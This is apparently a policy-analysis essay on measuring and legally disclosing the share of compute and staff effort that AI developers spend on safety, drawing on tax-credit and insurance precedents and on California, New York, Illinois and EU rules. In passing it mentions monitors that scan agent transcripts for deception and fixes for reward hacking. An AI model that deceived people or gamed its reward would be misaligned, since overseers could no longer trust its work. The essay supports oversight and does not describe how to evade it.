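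None of the four methods works well for a safety measure that affects every task. Suppose the company changes its scoring so that a model loses points for lying in any answer. This may make the model much more honest, but it adds almost no compute, and there is no separate group of safety tasks to measure. A safety share of compute will leave out improvements like this one, and crediting the whole run to safety would be a poor way to correct for that.

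### The research tax credit

US tax law has dealt with mixed research projects for decades. The federal research credit reduces a company's tax bill according to what it spends on qualifying research. Under section 41 of the Internal Revenue Code, "substantially all" of the research activities on a product or process must be part of a process of experimentation. Treasury regulations define that as at least 80 percent, measured by cost or another reasonable basis that the company applies consistently. The remaining activities can still qualify if they are research of a kind the law covers.

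Because a product that fails the test may contain a part that passes, the regulations include a shrinking-back rule. The company applies the test first to the whole product, then to the most significant subset of its elements, and then to smaller subsets until one passes or the most basic element fails. A carmaker whose new model is mostly conventional could claim for a new braking system, or for one valve within it.

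Shrinking back works well for mixed jobs. In the hypothetical month, the reinforcement learning run fails an 80 percent test because only a quarter of it serves safety, but the honesty and refusal tasks within it pass. The tests for danger pass in the same way. The company therefore counts 13 units, the same number as under the proportional rule.

The 80 percent threshold would work poorly for compute disclosure, because a company could add capability work to safety jobs and count all of it as safety. It could combine its 6 units of interpretability and oversight experiments with 1.5 units of capability experiments. The combined job would be exactly 80 percent safety, so all 7.5 units would count. Padding all 13 units of safety work this way would bring the total to 16.25, a quarter more than the true figure. Under a main-purpose rule, the company could nearly double the true figure. Rounding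 up saves a company from accounting for every hour of an engineer's week, but computer systems can log chip-hours automatically, so there is less reason to allow it in a disclosure law.

Court cases about the research tax credit also bear on the choice of records and methods. In *Little Sandy Coal v. Commissioner* (2023), a federal appeals court refused the credit to a shipbuilder's owner that could not show what fraction of its employees' work was experimentation. An AI company that estimated its fractions afterward would be in a similar position. In *Union Carbide v. Commissioner* (2012), a chemical company tested new production methods while making goods for sale, and claimed the cost of raw materials that it would have bought anyway. The court rejected the claim. This is the extra-cost principle, which would stop an AI company from claiming the whole cost of a training run because it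 had tested a safety method during that run.

### The medical loss ratio

Health insurance is a closer parallel because the law requires companies to report a share and sets a minimum for it. Under the Affordable Care Act of 2010, US insurers must spend at least 80 percent of premium income, after certain taxes and fees, on medical claims and activities that improve the quality of care. The minimum is 85 percent for large-group insurance. Insurers that fall short must pay their customers a rebate.

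Medical claims are fairly easy to identify, because a hospital or doctor sends a bill. Quality improvement is much harder to identify. It can include programmes that keep patients from returning to hospital, but an insurer can also argue that the office space and software behind those programmes improve quality. Suppose an insurer takes in $1 billion in premiums, pays $790 million in claims and spends $8 million on quality programmes. Ignoring the adjustments in the real formula, its ratio is 79.8 percent and it owes $2 million. If it also counts $5 million of overhead as quality improvement, the ratio becomes 80.3 percent and it owes nothing.

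Federal officials who examined insurers' reports found that some had counted overhead such as office space, human resources and marketing as quality improvement. In 2022 the Department of Health and Human Services narrowed the category to spending directly related to quality improvement. An earlier rule, which the department issued in 2018, let insurers claim a flat 0.8 percent of premiums for quality improvement without itemising their spending, but a federal court struck that option down in 2021.

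The 2022 correction is a good model for shared compute. AI companies also have overhead, such as spare chips, storage and the systems that schedule jobs, and could assign a generous part of it to safety. A law should exclude this overhead from safety compute unless the company can link it directly to a safety job. A flat allowance would be especially unhelpful in a disclosure duty, because if every developer could claim 25 percent of its reinforcement learning as safety compute without keeping records, that part of the figure would depend only on how much reinforcement learning the company did, regardless of how much of it served safety.

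The insurance regulations also require an insurer to report each expense under one heading, or to divide it between headings if part of it belongs under another. This prevents double counting. A similar rule would keep an AI company from reporting the same evaluations both as safety research and as part of a training run.

Most of the numerator in the insurance ratio consists of bills from outside providers, so inflated quality spending can move the ratio by only a few points. But an AI company's safety compute figure comes almost entirely from its own logs and labels, so an equally vague category could account for most of the reported share. AI regulators therefore have more reason to write the narrow rule at the start. Companies would have less reason to inflate the figure under a disclosure duty without a minimum, because they would have no rebate to avoid.

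### A rule for mixed jobs

A clause based on these precedents could read:

If a job serves both safety and another purpose, the developer must count only the chip-hours that meet the definition of safety compute, based on records made while the job ran. If the records do not separate those chip-hours from the rest, the developer must report the whole job on a separate line for undivided work and count none of it as safety compute.

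With full records, the invented company would report 13 percent. If it had no breakdown of its reinforcement learning, it would report 8 percent as safety (6 units of experiments and 2 of tests for danger) and 20 percent as undivided. Readers would know that the true share was between 8 and 28 percent. A company that wanted credit for its honesty training would have a reason to label the tasks. The same rule can cover jobs that AI agents launch, provided the log connects each job to the project it serves.

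The clause could tempt companies to shrink back too far. A company that spent 50 units of compute on pre-training could search the training data for documents about ethics or law, find that they made up 2 percent of it, and claim 1 unit as safety compute. Requiring the company to record a part's safety purpose before the job begins would prevent most such claims, because nobody would have planned pre-training around those documents. A minimum size for the part, such as 5 percent of the job, would also help, but companies would lose credit for small safety components of very large runs. In a 50-unit run, they would lose credit for any part under 2.5 units, and the company's entire testing for dangerous capabilities uses less than that. The advance record is therefore the better safeguard, and the law could save the minimum for jobs so small that labelling their parts isn't worth the effort.

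## Counting the work of staff and AI agents

A share of compute undercounts safety work that depends mainly on people, such as reading a model's answers closely or deciding which dangers to test for. The calls to spend a third of research budgets on safety included this work because they counted salaries. When people did all the research, effort meant their time, and a company could measure it by headcount, hours or payroll. AI agents now do some of the research, and there is no agreed way to compare an agent's work with a person's.

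### Headcount, hours and payroll

A hypothetical company has 1,000 research and engineering staff, 150 of them in safety teams, so its safety share by headcount is 15 percent. If 60 of the 150 spend only half their time on safety, the company has the equivalent of 120 full-time safety staff, or 12 percent. If 200 people in other teams each spend a tenth of their time testing for dangerous capabilities, that adds the equivalent of 20 more and brings the share to 14 percent. Both corrections depend on how staff divide their time, which an organisation chart doesn't show.

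Team names are also unreliable. If the company gave the name "alignment" to a 50-person team that works on the tone of its models, its safety share would rise from 15 to 20 percent without anyone changing jobs. A reorganisation can have the opposite effect. When OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, the team's headcount fell to zero, but OpenAI said that safety work continued elsewhere, and headcount could not show whether that was true.

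Recording hours by project would correct for split time, but salaried researchers rarely keep timesheets. Estimates made months later are weak evidence, as the shipbuilder's owner found when it claimed the research tax credit. Staff surveys are easier to run but can also be unreliable. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a survey of how Anthropic's staff used AI, which the company had cited in a risk report. METR concluded that the results provided little evidence about the level of risk because of the sample size, the framing and coarseness of the questions, and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. A survey asking researchers how much of their week went to safety would probably have similar weaknesses, and knowing that the company planned to publish the result could bias their answers.

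Payroll records are more exact, but they measure pay, not time worked. If the 150 safety staff cost an average of $400,000 a year and the other 850 cost $600,000, safety accounts for 10.5 percent of payroll ($60 million of $570 million). A pay raise for the other teams would lower that share even if everyone worked the same hours.

All three measures also count every person's hour of work equally, which is less reasonable when some staff get far more help from AI than others. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Suppose AI quadruples the output of the invented company's other staff but only doubles that of its safety staff. The safety staff then produce about 8 percent of the company's output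 (300 ÷ 3,700) but still make up 15 percent of its headcount.

### How Anthropic rated Claude's part in its research

Anthropic's figures from September 2026 are the most detailed public attempt to measure what AI contributes to a company's research. The best known is that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the work. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, describes the method:

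1. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, including messages on Slack, the workplace chat service, and other documents.
2. It arranged them in a hierarchy of 542 task categories, of which 378 were at the most detailed level.
3. Claude investigated how staff and AI carried out the tasks.
4. A separate Claude model, acting as a judge, gave each an automation level.

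The levels come from a scale by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works without any human involvement. At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Work at AL4 rose from less than 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none reached AL5.

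The 26 percent is a share of tasks, so it can't be converted into a share of hours or chips. If each of the 378 detailed categories counted equally, 26 percent would be about 98 of them, however much work each contained. The judge is a version of the model whose work it rates. Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risk and that there is no standard method. An outside evaluator could check the judge by having people rate a few hundred of the same tasks.

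A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, objects to measuring the fraction of work done by AI, because having AI changes what work a company does. Anthropic's staff use Claude to do clean-up jobs and build exploratory tools that nobody would otherwise have done or built. Suppose agents lead 26 of a company's 100 tasks, and the company then gives them 50 clean-up jobs that it would previously have skipped. Agents now lead 76 of 150 tasks, or 51 percent, but they still lead only 26 of the original 100.

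None of this shows how much of the AI-led work is safety research. The closest figure is 12 percent, for the week of 13 to 20 July, but news reports disagree about what it means. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports it as the share of all research compute used for AI-driven research. Soni, Mint and Business Today report it as the share of AI-driven research compute used for safety, twice the 6 percent for research as a whole. Scripps News combined the two numbers into a range of 6 to 12 percent of computing resources for "safety monitoring", which is a different activity from safety research.

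The 12 percent is more likely to be the share of AI-driven research compute that went to safety, as Soni, Mint and Business Today report, than the share of all research compute that AI-driven research used, as EconoTimes reports. Anthropic called its figures conservative because it counts evenly mixed work as capability work, which would lower a safety share but wouldn't affect the share of research that AI carries out. Safety received 6 percent of all research compute, so if 12 percent is a safety share, AI-driven research can have used at most about half of all research compute. If EconoTimes is right, safety's part of AI-driven research could be anything from nothing to half. Anthropic could have prevented the confusion by publishing the chip-hours behind each percentage.

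### Adding agents to people

Anthropic had 30,000 agents working at any one time in August. If they ran all week, they would work about 5 million agent-hours, as many as 126,000 people on a 40-hour week. But they may spend much of that time waiting. If the billion or so agent decisions that Anthropic analysed that month came from the same 30,000 agents, each agent made roughly one every 80 seconds.

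Suppose the invented company now has 10,000 agents, of which 400 work on safety. If each agent counts as a person, the safety share is 550 out of 11,000, or 5 percent. The share has fallen from 15 percent even though the safety teams have lost no staff and gained 400 agents. It fell because the other teams have 9,600 agents, about 11 per staff member, while the safety teams have fewer than three per staff member.

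The result depends on how many people an agent is worth.

| What one agent counts as | Safety share |
|---|---|
| Nothing (staff only) | 15.0% |
| A tenth of a person | 9.5% |
| One person | 5.0% |
| 4.2 people (168 hours a week against 40) | 4.3% |

As the weight given to agents rises, the share approaches 4 percent, the safety teams' share of the agents. A company could therefore report almost any share between 4 and 15 percent by choosing a weight.

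Staff and agents can both be measured in dollars, but the agents then barely affect the result. If one chip can run ten agents and costs $2 an hour, the 10,000 agents cost about $17.5 million a year. Adding that to the $570 million payroll lowers the safety share only from 10.5 to 10.3 percent. The change is small because agents are cheap, however much work they do.

The simplest solution is to publish separate figures, 15 percent of staff and 4 percent of agents. The two kinds of labour aren't interchangeable. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint on Anthropic's work. A safety team with thousands of agents and three people to check their results would be short of people, and a combined total would hide the shortage.

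### Units for agent labour

Besides counting agents, a company can measure the work of AI agents in agent-hours, tokens, chip-hours or human-equivalent hours. A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one, that a model reads or writes. Human-equivalent hours are the hours people would have needed to do the same work.

Changing a company's model affects each unit differently. Suppose all 10,000 agents use the same model, so the 400 safety agents account for 4 percent in every unit. The safety teams then switch to a different model and do the same work.

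| New model for safety agents | Agents or agent-hours | Tokens | Chip-hours | Human-equivalent hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast, same chip-hours per token | 2.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Same speed, half the chip-hours per token | 4.0% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| Half as many tokens for the same work | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |

Only human-equivalent hours stay constant, but someone has to guess how long people would have taken. Claude completed a set of more than 800 software fixes in April 2026, and one Anthropic engineer estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. A company that credited its agents with four years of labour for this would be counting work that no manager would have assigned to a person.

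The safety research project on weak supervisors, described earlier, amounts to 800 agent-hours, some 9,000 chip-hours or roughly 340 human-hours, depending on the unit. Its agents worked 800 hours and used $18,000 of compute, which comes to some 9,000 chip-hours at $2 each. The two human researchers worked about 80 hours in their week. If progress were proportional to effort, they would have needed about 340 hours (80 × 97 ÷ 23) to match the agents, but research rarely works that way, and they might never have matched them.

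A good conversion rate between the work of agents and people also seems unlikely soon. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and let it interview researchers. METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, wrote that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the research. If insiders can't settle that, a regulator shouldn't base a legal figure on an estimate of the speedup.

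Chip-hours are the best main unit for agent labour. They don't measure how much an agent achieves, but computers can log them automatically, and they can be added to the compute used for experiments and training. Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Agent-hours are worth publishing too, because a fall in chip-hours while agent-hours held steady would suggest a model that uses less compute rather than a smaller effort.

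### Linking jobs to the agents that start them

An agent's inference may need far less compute than the experiments it launches. In the invented company, the agents' inference occupies 1,000 chips, of which 40 run safety agents. Suppose the agents also launch all the company's experiments, which occupy 20,000 chips, 1,600 of them for safety. Counting only the agents' inference gives a safety share of 4 percent, and counting the experiments too gives 7.8 percent (1,640 ÷ 21,000).

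To get the second figure, the company has to know which agent started each job and what the agent was working on. This is difficult because, as Wheatley notes, an agent may delegate dozens of tasks to sub-agents, so a training run may be several steps away from the person whose request led to it. In the logs that Dean and Larsen propose, the entry for a research job links to the agent that started it and to any jobs or agents that the job itself started. The entry for an agent's inference links to the research jobs the agent launched. An auditor could follow these links in either direction and would find a gap in the logs wherever a job appeared at only one end.

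The log entries identify the owner of a research job and the API key behind an agent's inference, which is a code that shows which account sent a request. If a department shares one key, the log won't distinguish its safety project from its other work, so a disclosure rule should also require a project name. By default, each new job could take the project name of the agent that started it. But an agent on a safety project might then start a large capability run that counted as safety. Jobs above a certain size should therefore need their own statement of purpose, which the agent can write and a person in the project can approve.

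Missing links matter because the safety share is small. If the company can't trace 5 percent of its research compute, the share it reports could differ from a true share of 7.8 percent by several points. The untraced jobs belong on the separate line for undivided work.

Sessions that change purpose halfway are also difficult to count. A researcher might ask an agent to repair an interpretability tool and then, in the same session, to speed up the loading of pre-training data. The company could split the session at the request that changed the subject and assign the chip-hours on each side to a different project. Dividing the chip-hours in proportion to the number of requests would be less accurate, because later requests in a long session often use more compute, as the model has to process everything that came before.

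Some of the work AI agents do serves every team. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude found the faulty setting in about two hours. Some of those jobs may have been safety experiments, but dividing the repair among the jobs would be pointless. Companies should record shared repairs as overhead, which counts as safety compute only when the company can link it to a safety job.

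Tools that agents build require a slightly different rule because they stay in use after the agent has finished. Suppose a safety team's agent spends 50 chip-hours building a program that searches the transcripts of other agents for signs of deception. Capability researchers later spend 5,000 chip-hours using it to find out why their agents fail at programming. The 50 hours can count as safety, based on the purpose recorded at the start, but the 5,000 should count towards the project that used the tool. Otherwise a company could label a popular tool as safety work and then count all the compute its staff used with it as safety spending.

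### Monitoring that grows with the agents

Monitoring takes a lot of computing but little human labour. Anthropic's offline monitor flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every 1,000, which implies it examines 50 to 100 million. Only about 50 a week reach a person.

As a company adds agents, monitoring can increase the safety share as well as the amount of safety compute shown in the earlier example. Suppose monitoring takes 20 percent as much compute as the agents it watches, in line with Constantin's figure for OpenAI. The invented company then needs 200 chips to monitor its agents, bringing its total to 21,200. Counting the monitors as safety gives a share of 8.7 percent (1,840 ÷ 21,200), of which 7.7 points are research. Now suppose the company uses chips from capability experiments to run and monitor five times as many agents, with all the new ones working on capability.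 Monitoring grows to 1,000 chips and the share rises to 12.5 percent (2,640 ÷ 21,200), but safety research still has 1,640 chips.

If the company rents more chips instead, the effect on the safety share depends on what the new agents do. Agents that only write code add 20 chips of monitoring for every 100 chips they use, so a sixth of the added compute counts as safety. This raises any share below 16.7 percent. If the agents also run large experiments on additional chips, total compute grows much faster than monitoring, and the share can fall.

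The effect would be much greater in a count of agents. If the company ran one monitor beside each of its 10,000 agents and called every monitor a safety agent, safety agents would make up 10,400 of 20,000, or 52 percent. A disclosure rule should exclude monitors from the count of agents.

### A draft definition of internal agent labour

Dean and Larsen's category of internal inference is too broad for measuring labour because it covers more than agents. A narrower definition could read as follows.

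> "Internal agent labour" means inference for a developer's own research or engineering in which an AI model takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as writing code, running tests or starting jobs. It includes inference by agents that other agents start or that the developer rents from another company. It excludes the jobs that agents start, practice attempts during training, tests of a model's abilities, and monitoring. The developer must report internal agent labour in chip-hours and state how much of it served safety projects.

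Applied to some likely cases, the definition gives these results.

| Case | Internal agent labour? |
|---|---|
| An employee asks a chatbot to explain an error message | No, the model gives an answer and takes no actions |
| An agent fixes a bug while an engineer approves each step | Yes |
| An agent divides a task among 20 sub-agents | Yes, all 21 agents count |
| An agent starts a training run | Only the agent's own inference, since the run is experiment compute |
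| A model attempts programming tasks during reinforcement learning | No, this is training |
| An agent answers customers' support questions | No, this is not research or engineering |

The definition includes agents whether or not a person approves each step, because otherwise a company could make staff click an approval button and report almost no agent labour. The rule therefore covers agents at both AL3 and AL4, and the company doesn't have to decide which level applies.

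The exclusion for tests is easier to abuse. For each new model, Anthropic gives Claude some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made the code run about 52 times faster, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it run four times faster. A company could set the same exercise using code from its real training system and then adopt the result, and the agents' valuable engineering work would never appear in the figures. The clause should therefore exclude a test only if the developer uses the output solely to measure the model.

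Rented agents are difficult to count for a more practical reason, which is that the supplier's bill may list tokens and a price but not the chips involved. The developer would have to ask the supplier for a conversion rate or estimate one, and it should mark the result as an estimate. Otherwise, a company that moved its capability agents to a supplier could choose a low rate, which would shrink its total and raise its safety share.

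## Putting the duty into law

California's and New York's laws on frontier AI do not require companies to report the share of compute and effort they spend on safety, and neither did the May 2026 text of the Illinois bill that became law that July. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (models that can do many kinds of tasks) asks companies to give risk management enough resources but not to publish the amount.

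### The nearest wording in existing law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The strictest duties fall on those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each of these must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it approaches ten subjects, such as testing for dangerous capabilities and protecting model weights from theft. The ten subjects, listed in the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), do not include the amount of money, staff or compute that goes to safety. The nearest is "Instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes", which a company could cover by describing a committee and a responsible executive.

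SB 53 also requires a report with each new model, reports of serious incidents, and a quarterly summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models. The summary is the only regular report on what happens inside the company, and it goes confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators removed these assessments from the public disclosure requirements while amending the bill. They could easily do the same with a compute figure.

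New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act lists the same ten subjects and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators rewrote it in early 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, and the governor signed the new version in March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). Unlike California's law, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services and lets it consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. The office could therefore try to require developers, by regulation, to disclose their safety share.

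A company could challenge such a regulation. The act gives three examples of what the office might ask for: information after a critical incident, plans for sharing information, and copies of safety frameworks. None of these resembles a regular report on compute. The phrase "may consider" is also weaker than "may require". The office could reply that the act introduces its examples with "including but not limited to", and that the legislature found mandatory, standardized disclosures necessary to give the government and the public timely information. The office could also ask for the compute share in the disclosure statement that every large developer must file, which has to contain "all the information required by the office". But a company must renew that statement whenever its contents change materially, and the compute share might change that much every month.

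Illinois is the first state to require an annual independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law firm Latham & Watkins says the law takes effect in January 2027 and the audits begin a year later. The May text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), requires the auditor to assess the company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" who carry out the law's requirements. An auditor could reasonably conclude that a safety chief who can't get chips is not empowered, but would have no duty to calculate the share of compute or effort the company spends on safety.

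The EU comes closest on resources. The European Commission has confirmed that companies can follow the *Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of the code's safety chapter. Meta did not sign and has to demonstrate compliance in another way. Commitment 8 of the code includes "allocating appropriate resources to actors who have been assigned responsibilities for managing systemic risk", and the detailed measure under it counts computing among those resources. Kodama and Chen write that, under another part of the code, evaluation teams and outside evaluators should have "Adequate compute, staff, and engineering resources".

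This requirement differs from a safety share in two ways. The code covers people who manage and test for risk, so a company could comply while giving interpretability research almost nothing. The code also sets no number for what is "appropriate", so a company that spends 1 percent of its compute on evaluations may comply if its evaluators have all the chips they need.

The EU has a way to obtain the figure. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules by requesting information, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It could ask a signatory how many chip-hours its evaluators received and how it decided this was enough. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for a wrong or misleading answer. But under the code's transparency chapter, the regulator may request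 only what is strictly necessary for its task and must keep the answers confidential. AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that the chapter's standard form covers the compute used to train a model. The form does not divide a company's compute by purpose.

### What the 2026 proposals would add

Anthropic published a plan for federal legislation in June 2026, three months before it proposed compute allocation as a public measurement. The summary in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* does not include a compute share. The closest provision requires "regular risk reports that describe their overall risk posture" and a published review of them by an independent evaluator. A legislator could add the share to those reports in one sentence. The plan would also tie civil penalties to a company's global revenue and raise them for repeated violations, so a false figure would bring much larger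 penalties than it does under state law.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes quarterly filings on the automation of AI research in four categories, one of which is safety, evaluation and oversight. Companies would report auditable measures, including "the share of compute devoted to autonomous work in each category". Autonomous work means work that AI systems do largely by themselves.

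That phrase has two possible meanings, and only one would let readers compare safety with capability work. Suppose a company uses 1,000 chip-hours on safety, of which 600 are autonomous, and 10,000 on other research, of which 6,000 are autonomous. If the company reports how much of each category is autonomous, it reports 60 percent for both, and readers can't tell that safety is the smaller category. If it reports autonomous work in each category as a share of all research compute, the figures are 5.5 percent and 54.5 percent, so readers can see that one-eleventh of the autonomous work is for safety. Neither version gives the safety share of all research, because both leave out work that people direct closely. Readers could calculate that share if the company also reported total chip-hours for each category. ARI would leave such measurement rules to the regulator.

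ARI would keep the filings confidential but require public summaries for the safety category, because it considers them less sensitive and more useful to the public. A summary of that category alone could report how much compute safety research used but omit the developer's total compute, which readers would need to calculate the share spent on safety.

According to the New York State Senate's summary, a 2026 bill, S10456, would have an office in the Department of Financial Services set minimum standards for companies' frameworks, to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk. If the bill passed, those standards might require companies to disclose the share of compute and effort they spend on safety, or even set a minimum share, though the summary mentions neither.

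### Which document should carry the figure

Dean and Larsen recommend publishing compute allocation through "a channel that punishes misreporting". They would start with the SB 53 framework and move as soon as possible to financial disclosures or a regulation with serious penalties.

| Vehicle | Who reports | How often | Who reads it | Penalty for a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 framework | Large developers that choose to include the figure | The company decides, and must review the framework yearly | Anyone | Up to $1 million per violation |
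| Securities filing | Companies that sell shares to the public | Quarterly and yearly | Investors and anyone else | Regulatory fines, investor lawsuits, and prison for deliberate fraud |
| New statute | Whichever developers the law covers | As the law provides | The public, a regulator or both | As the law provides |
| ARI's confidential filing | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in yearly training costs | Quarterly, and within four business days of a material change | A federal regulator, with public summaries on safety | Penalties for knowingly false statements, of no stated amount |

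A company can already use its SB 53 framework to promise to report its share, without anyone's permission. Kodama and Chen explain that failing to do what the framework promises is a violation. But the company writes the promise and can change it, as long as it publishes the changed framework and a justification within 30 days. A company whose share was falling could therefore stop reporting and say that its method needed more work.

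Securities filings carry the heaviest penalties of the four. Investors can sue over a materially false statement in the document a company files before selling shares, even if the company did not mean to deceive them. Chief executives and finance chiefs must also certify regular reports, and can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. These rules help only if the figure is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. A safety share might be material to Anthropic's investors, because the company markets itself partly on safety. It would probably matter much less to investors in Alphabet, whose AI laboratory is one part of a very large group. An investor who sues over a regular report must also show that the falsehood caused a loss. The people whom neglected safety research might harm are mostly not shareholders, and private companies do not file these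 reports.

Congress could require AI developers to report their safety share in securities filings. In 2010 it made companies report whether their products contained certain minerals from the Democratic Republic of Congo or neighbouring countries, to help reduce violence there. That requirement is a useful example because its purpose was also social and companies challenged it in court.

A confidential report to an agency could include much more detail than a public one, such as which projects used the most compute. If the agency were federal, punishing false reports would not require a new law, since knowingly making a materially false statement to the federal government is already a crime with a penalty of up to five years in prison. But researchers, journalists and job candidates could not use the figure, so it would put pressure on companies only through officials.

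A new statute can combine these features by requiring a short public table with chip-hours for each use and a confidential annex with project descriptions. Passing one would take longer than the other routes. In the meantime, a willing company could test the definitions in its SB 53 framework before legislators copied them.

### Whether SB 53 would punish a false figure

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or their management of that risk. It also prohibits large developers from making such statements about how they implement their frameworks. Whether these rules cover a figure for safety compute depends mainly on where the company publishes it.

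Suppose a company states in a blog post that 12 percent of its research compute goes to safety, when the true share is 6 percent. To bring a case under the act, the state Attorney General would have to argue that the post is about managing catastrophic risk. The act defines that risk as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction, certain autonomous crimes, or a model that escapes control. Research on keeping models under control addresses that kind of risk, but work on bias or privacy does not. The company could reply that the post described its research budget, not how it manages catastrophic risk. The Attorney General would have a reasonable case, but no court has settled the question.

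The case is much stronger if the framework commits the company to publish the share every quarter and sets out the method for calculating it. A false figure would then be a false statement about how the company implements its framework, whatever kind of research the figure covers. The company would also have broken the framework by not following the method. A company that wants its figure to be credible should therefore put the method and schedule in the framework, not just the latest number.

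The word "misleading" also helps, because a disclosure can mislead even when its underlying numbers are true. Dean and Larsen's illustrative company could report 11.8 percent by counting its classifiers as safety but leaving them out of the total, and a reader who was not told about the mismatch would get the wrong idea.

The act has an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. The committee analysis shows that legislators added it while amending the bill. The exception would not protect a company that invented chip-hours, but it would often protect one that labelled too much work as safety. If the framework defines safety compute as "work that makes our models safer", a manager who counts fixes for reward hacking has a good defence. If the framework includes a narrow definition and a rule for mixed jobs, that defence is much weaker. The act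 does not define "materially", so the parties could argue over whether an error of half a percentage point is material.

Penalties are the weakest part. By Tom's Hardware's estimates, Anthropic spent about $5.93 billion or more on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, so one percentage point was worth about $59 million. Two false quarterly reports over that period would cost a company at most $2 million in California, if each counted as one violation. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, so if they had similar duties, the total would be at most $10 million. A company with Anthropic's spending that overstated its safety share by one percentage point would still be about $49 million better off than one that provided the compute.

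The penalties in the original bills would have come closer to removing that advantage. California's maximum was $10 million before legislators cut it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York's was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones before it was also cut. Two false reports would have cost a developer up to $20 million in California and $40 million in New York, about the same as the value of one point.

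Companies also care about their reputation, and executives dislike signing documents that could be used against them in court. Dean and Larsen expect a disclosure requirement to prompt a lot of internal checking, because the chief executive and the board would want to be sure they were not lying. Such checking seems likely even if fines are small, but it gives no protection against executives who intend to deceive.

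### Trade secrets

A company can object that its use of compute is a trade secret. SB 53 and the New York act let developers redact trade secrets from the documents they publish, and the May text in Illinois has the same provision. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the original for five years. A company that included its safety share in a framework might therefore black out the number.

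Courts sometimes protect trade secrets from disclosure laws. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to give the state a list of each brand's ingredients, which the state could then publish. The court held that the state would be taking the companies' property without paying for it.

The share of research compute a developer spends on safety has a much weaker claim to trade-secret protection than a cigarette's ingredient list, because a rival could use the list to copy the cigarette but couldn't use the percentage to copy a model. Anthropic has also published its own share, which makes it hard for other developers to argue that theirs must stay secret. The claim is stronger for figures broken down by project or by week, from which rivals could infer a company's methods and training dates. A law could meet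 this objection by barring companies from redacting the quarterly totals but letting them redact project descriptions.

### Compelled speech

The US Constitution's First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to silence it, and companies have used it to challenge disclosure laws. The case most relevant to a Californian duty is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which X, formerly Twitter, challenged a California law before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers the state. The law required large social media platforms to report twice a year on how they moderated content, including whether and how their terms of service defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation.

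The court held that this part of the law probably violated the First Amendment. It reasoned that the reports went beyond ordinary commercial information, such as the terms of a sale, because a platform had to reveal its views on politically contested subjects. California therefore had to satisfy strict scrutiny, the most demanding test, which requires a law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The court suggested that a narrower law might, for example, require a platform to disclose whether it moderated a category of speech without requiring it to define that category. California later settled the case and agreed not to enforce the disputed provisions.

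An AI company could argue that "safety" is just as contested. Experts disagree about whether it includes work on bias, reward hacking or refusals, so reporting a safety share would force the company to take sides. The argument is stronger against a law that makes each company publish and defend its own definition, which would be close to what California required of social media platforms.

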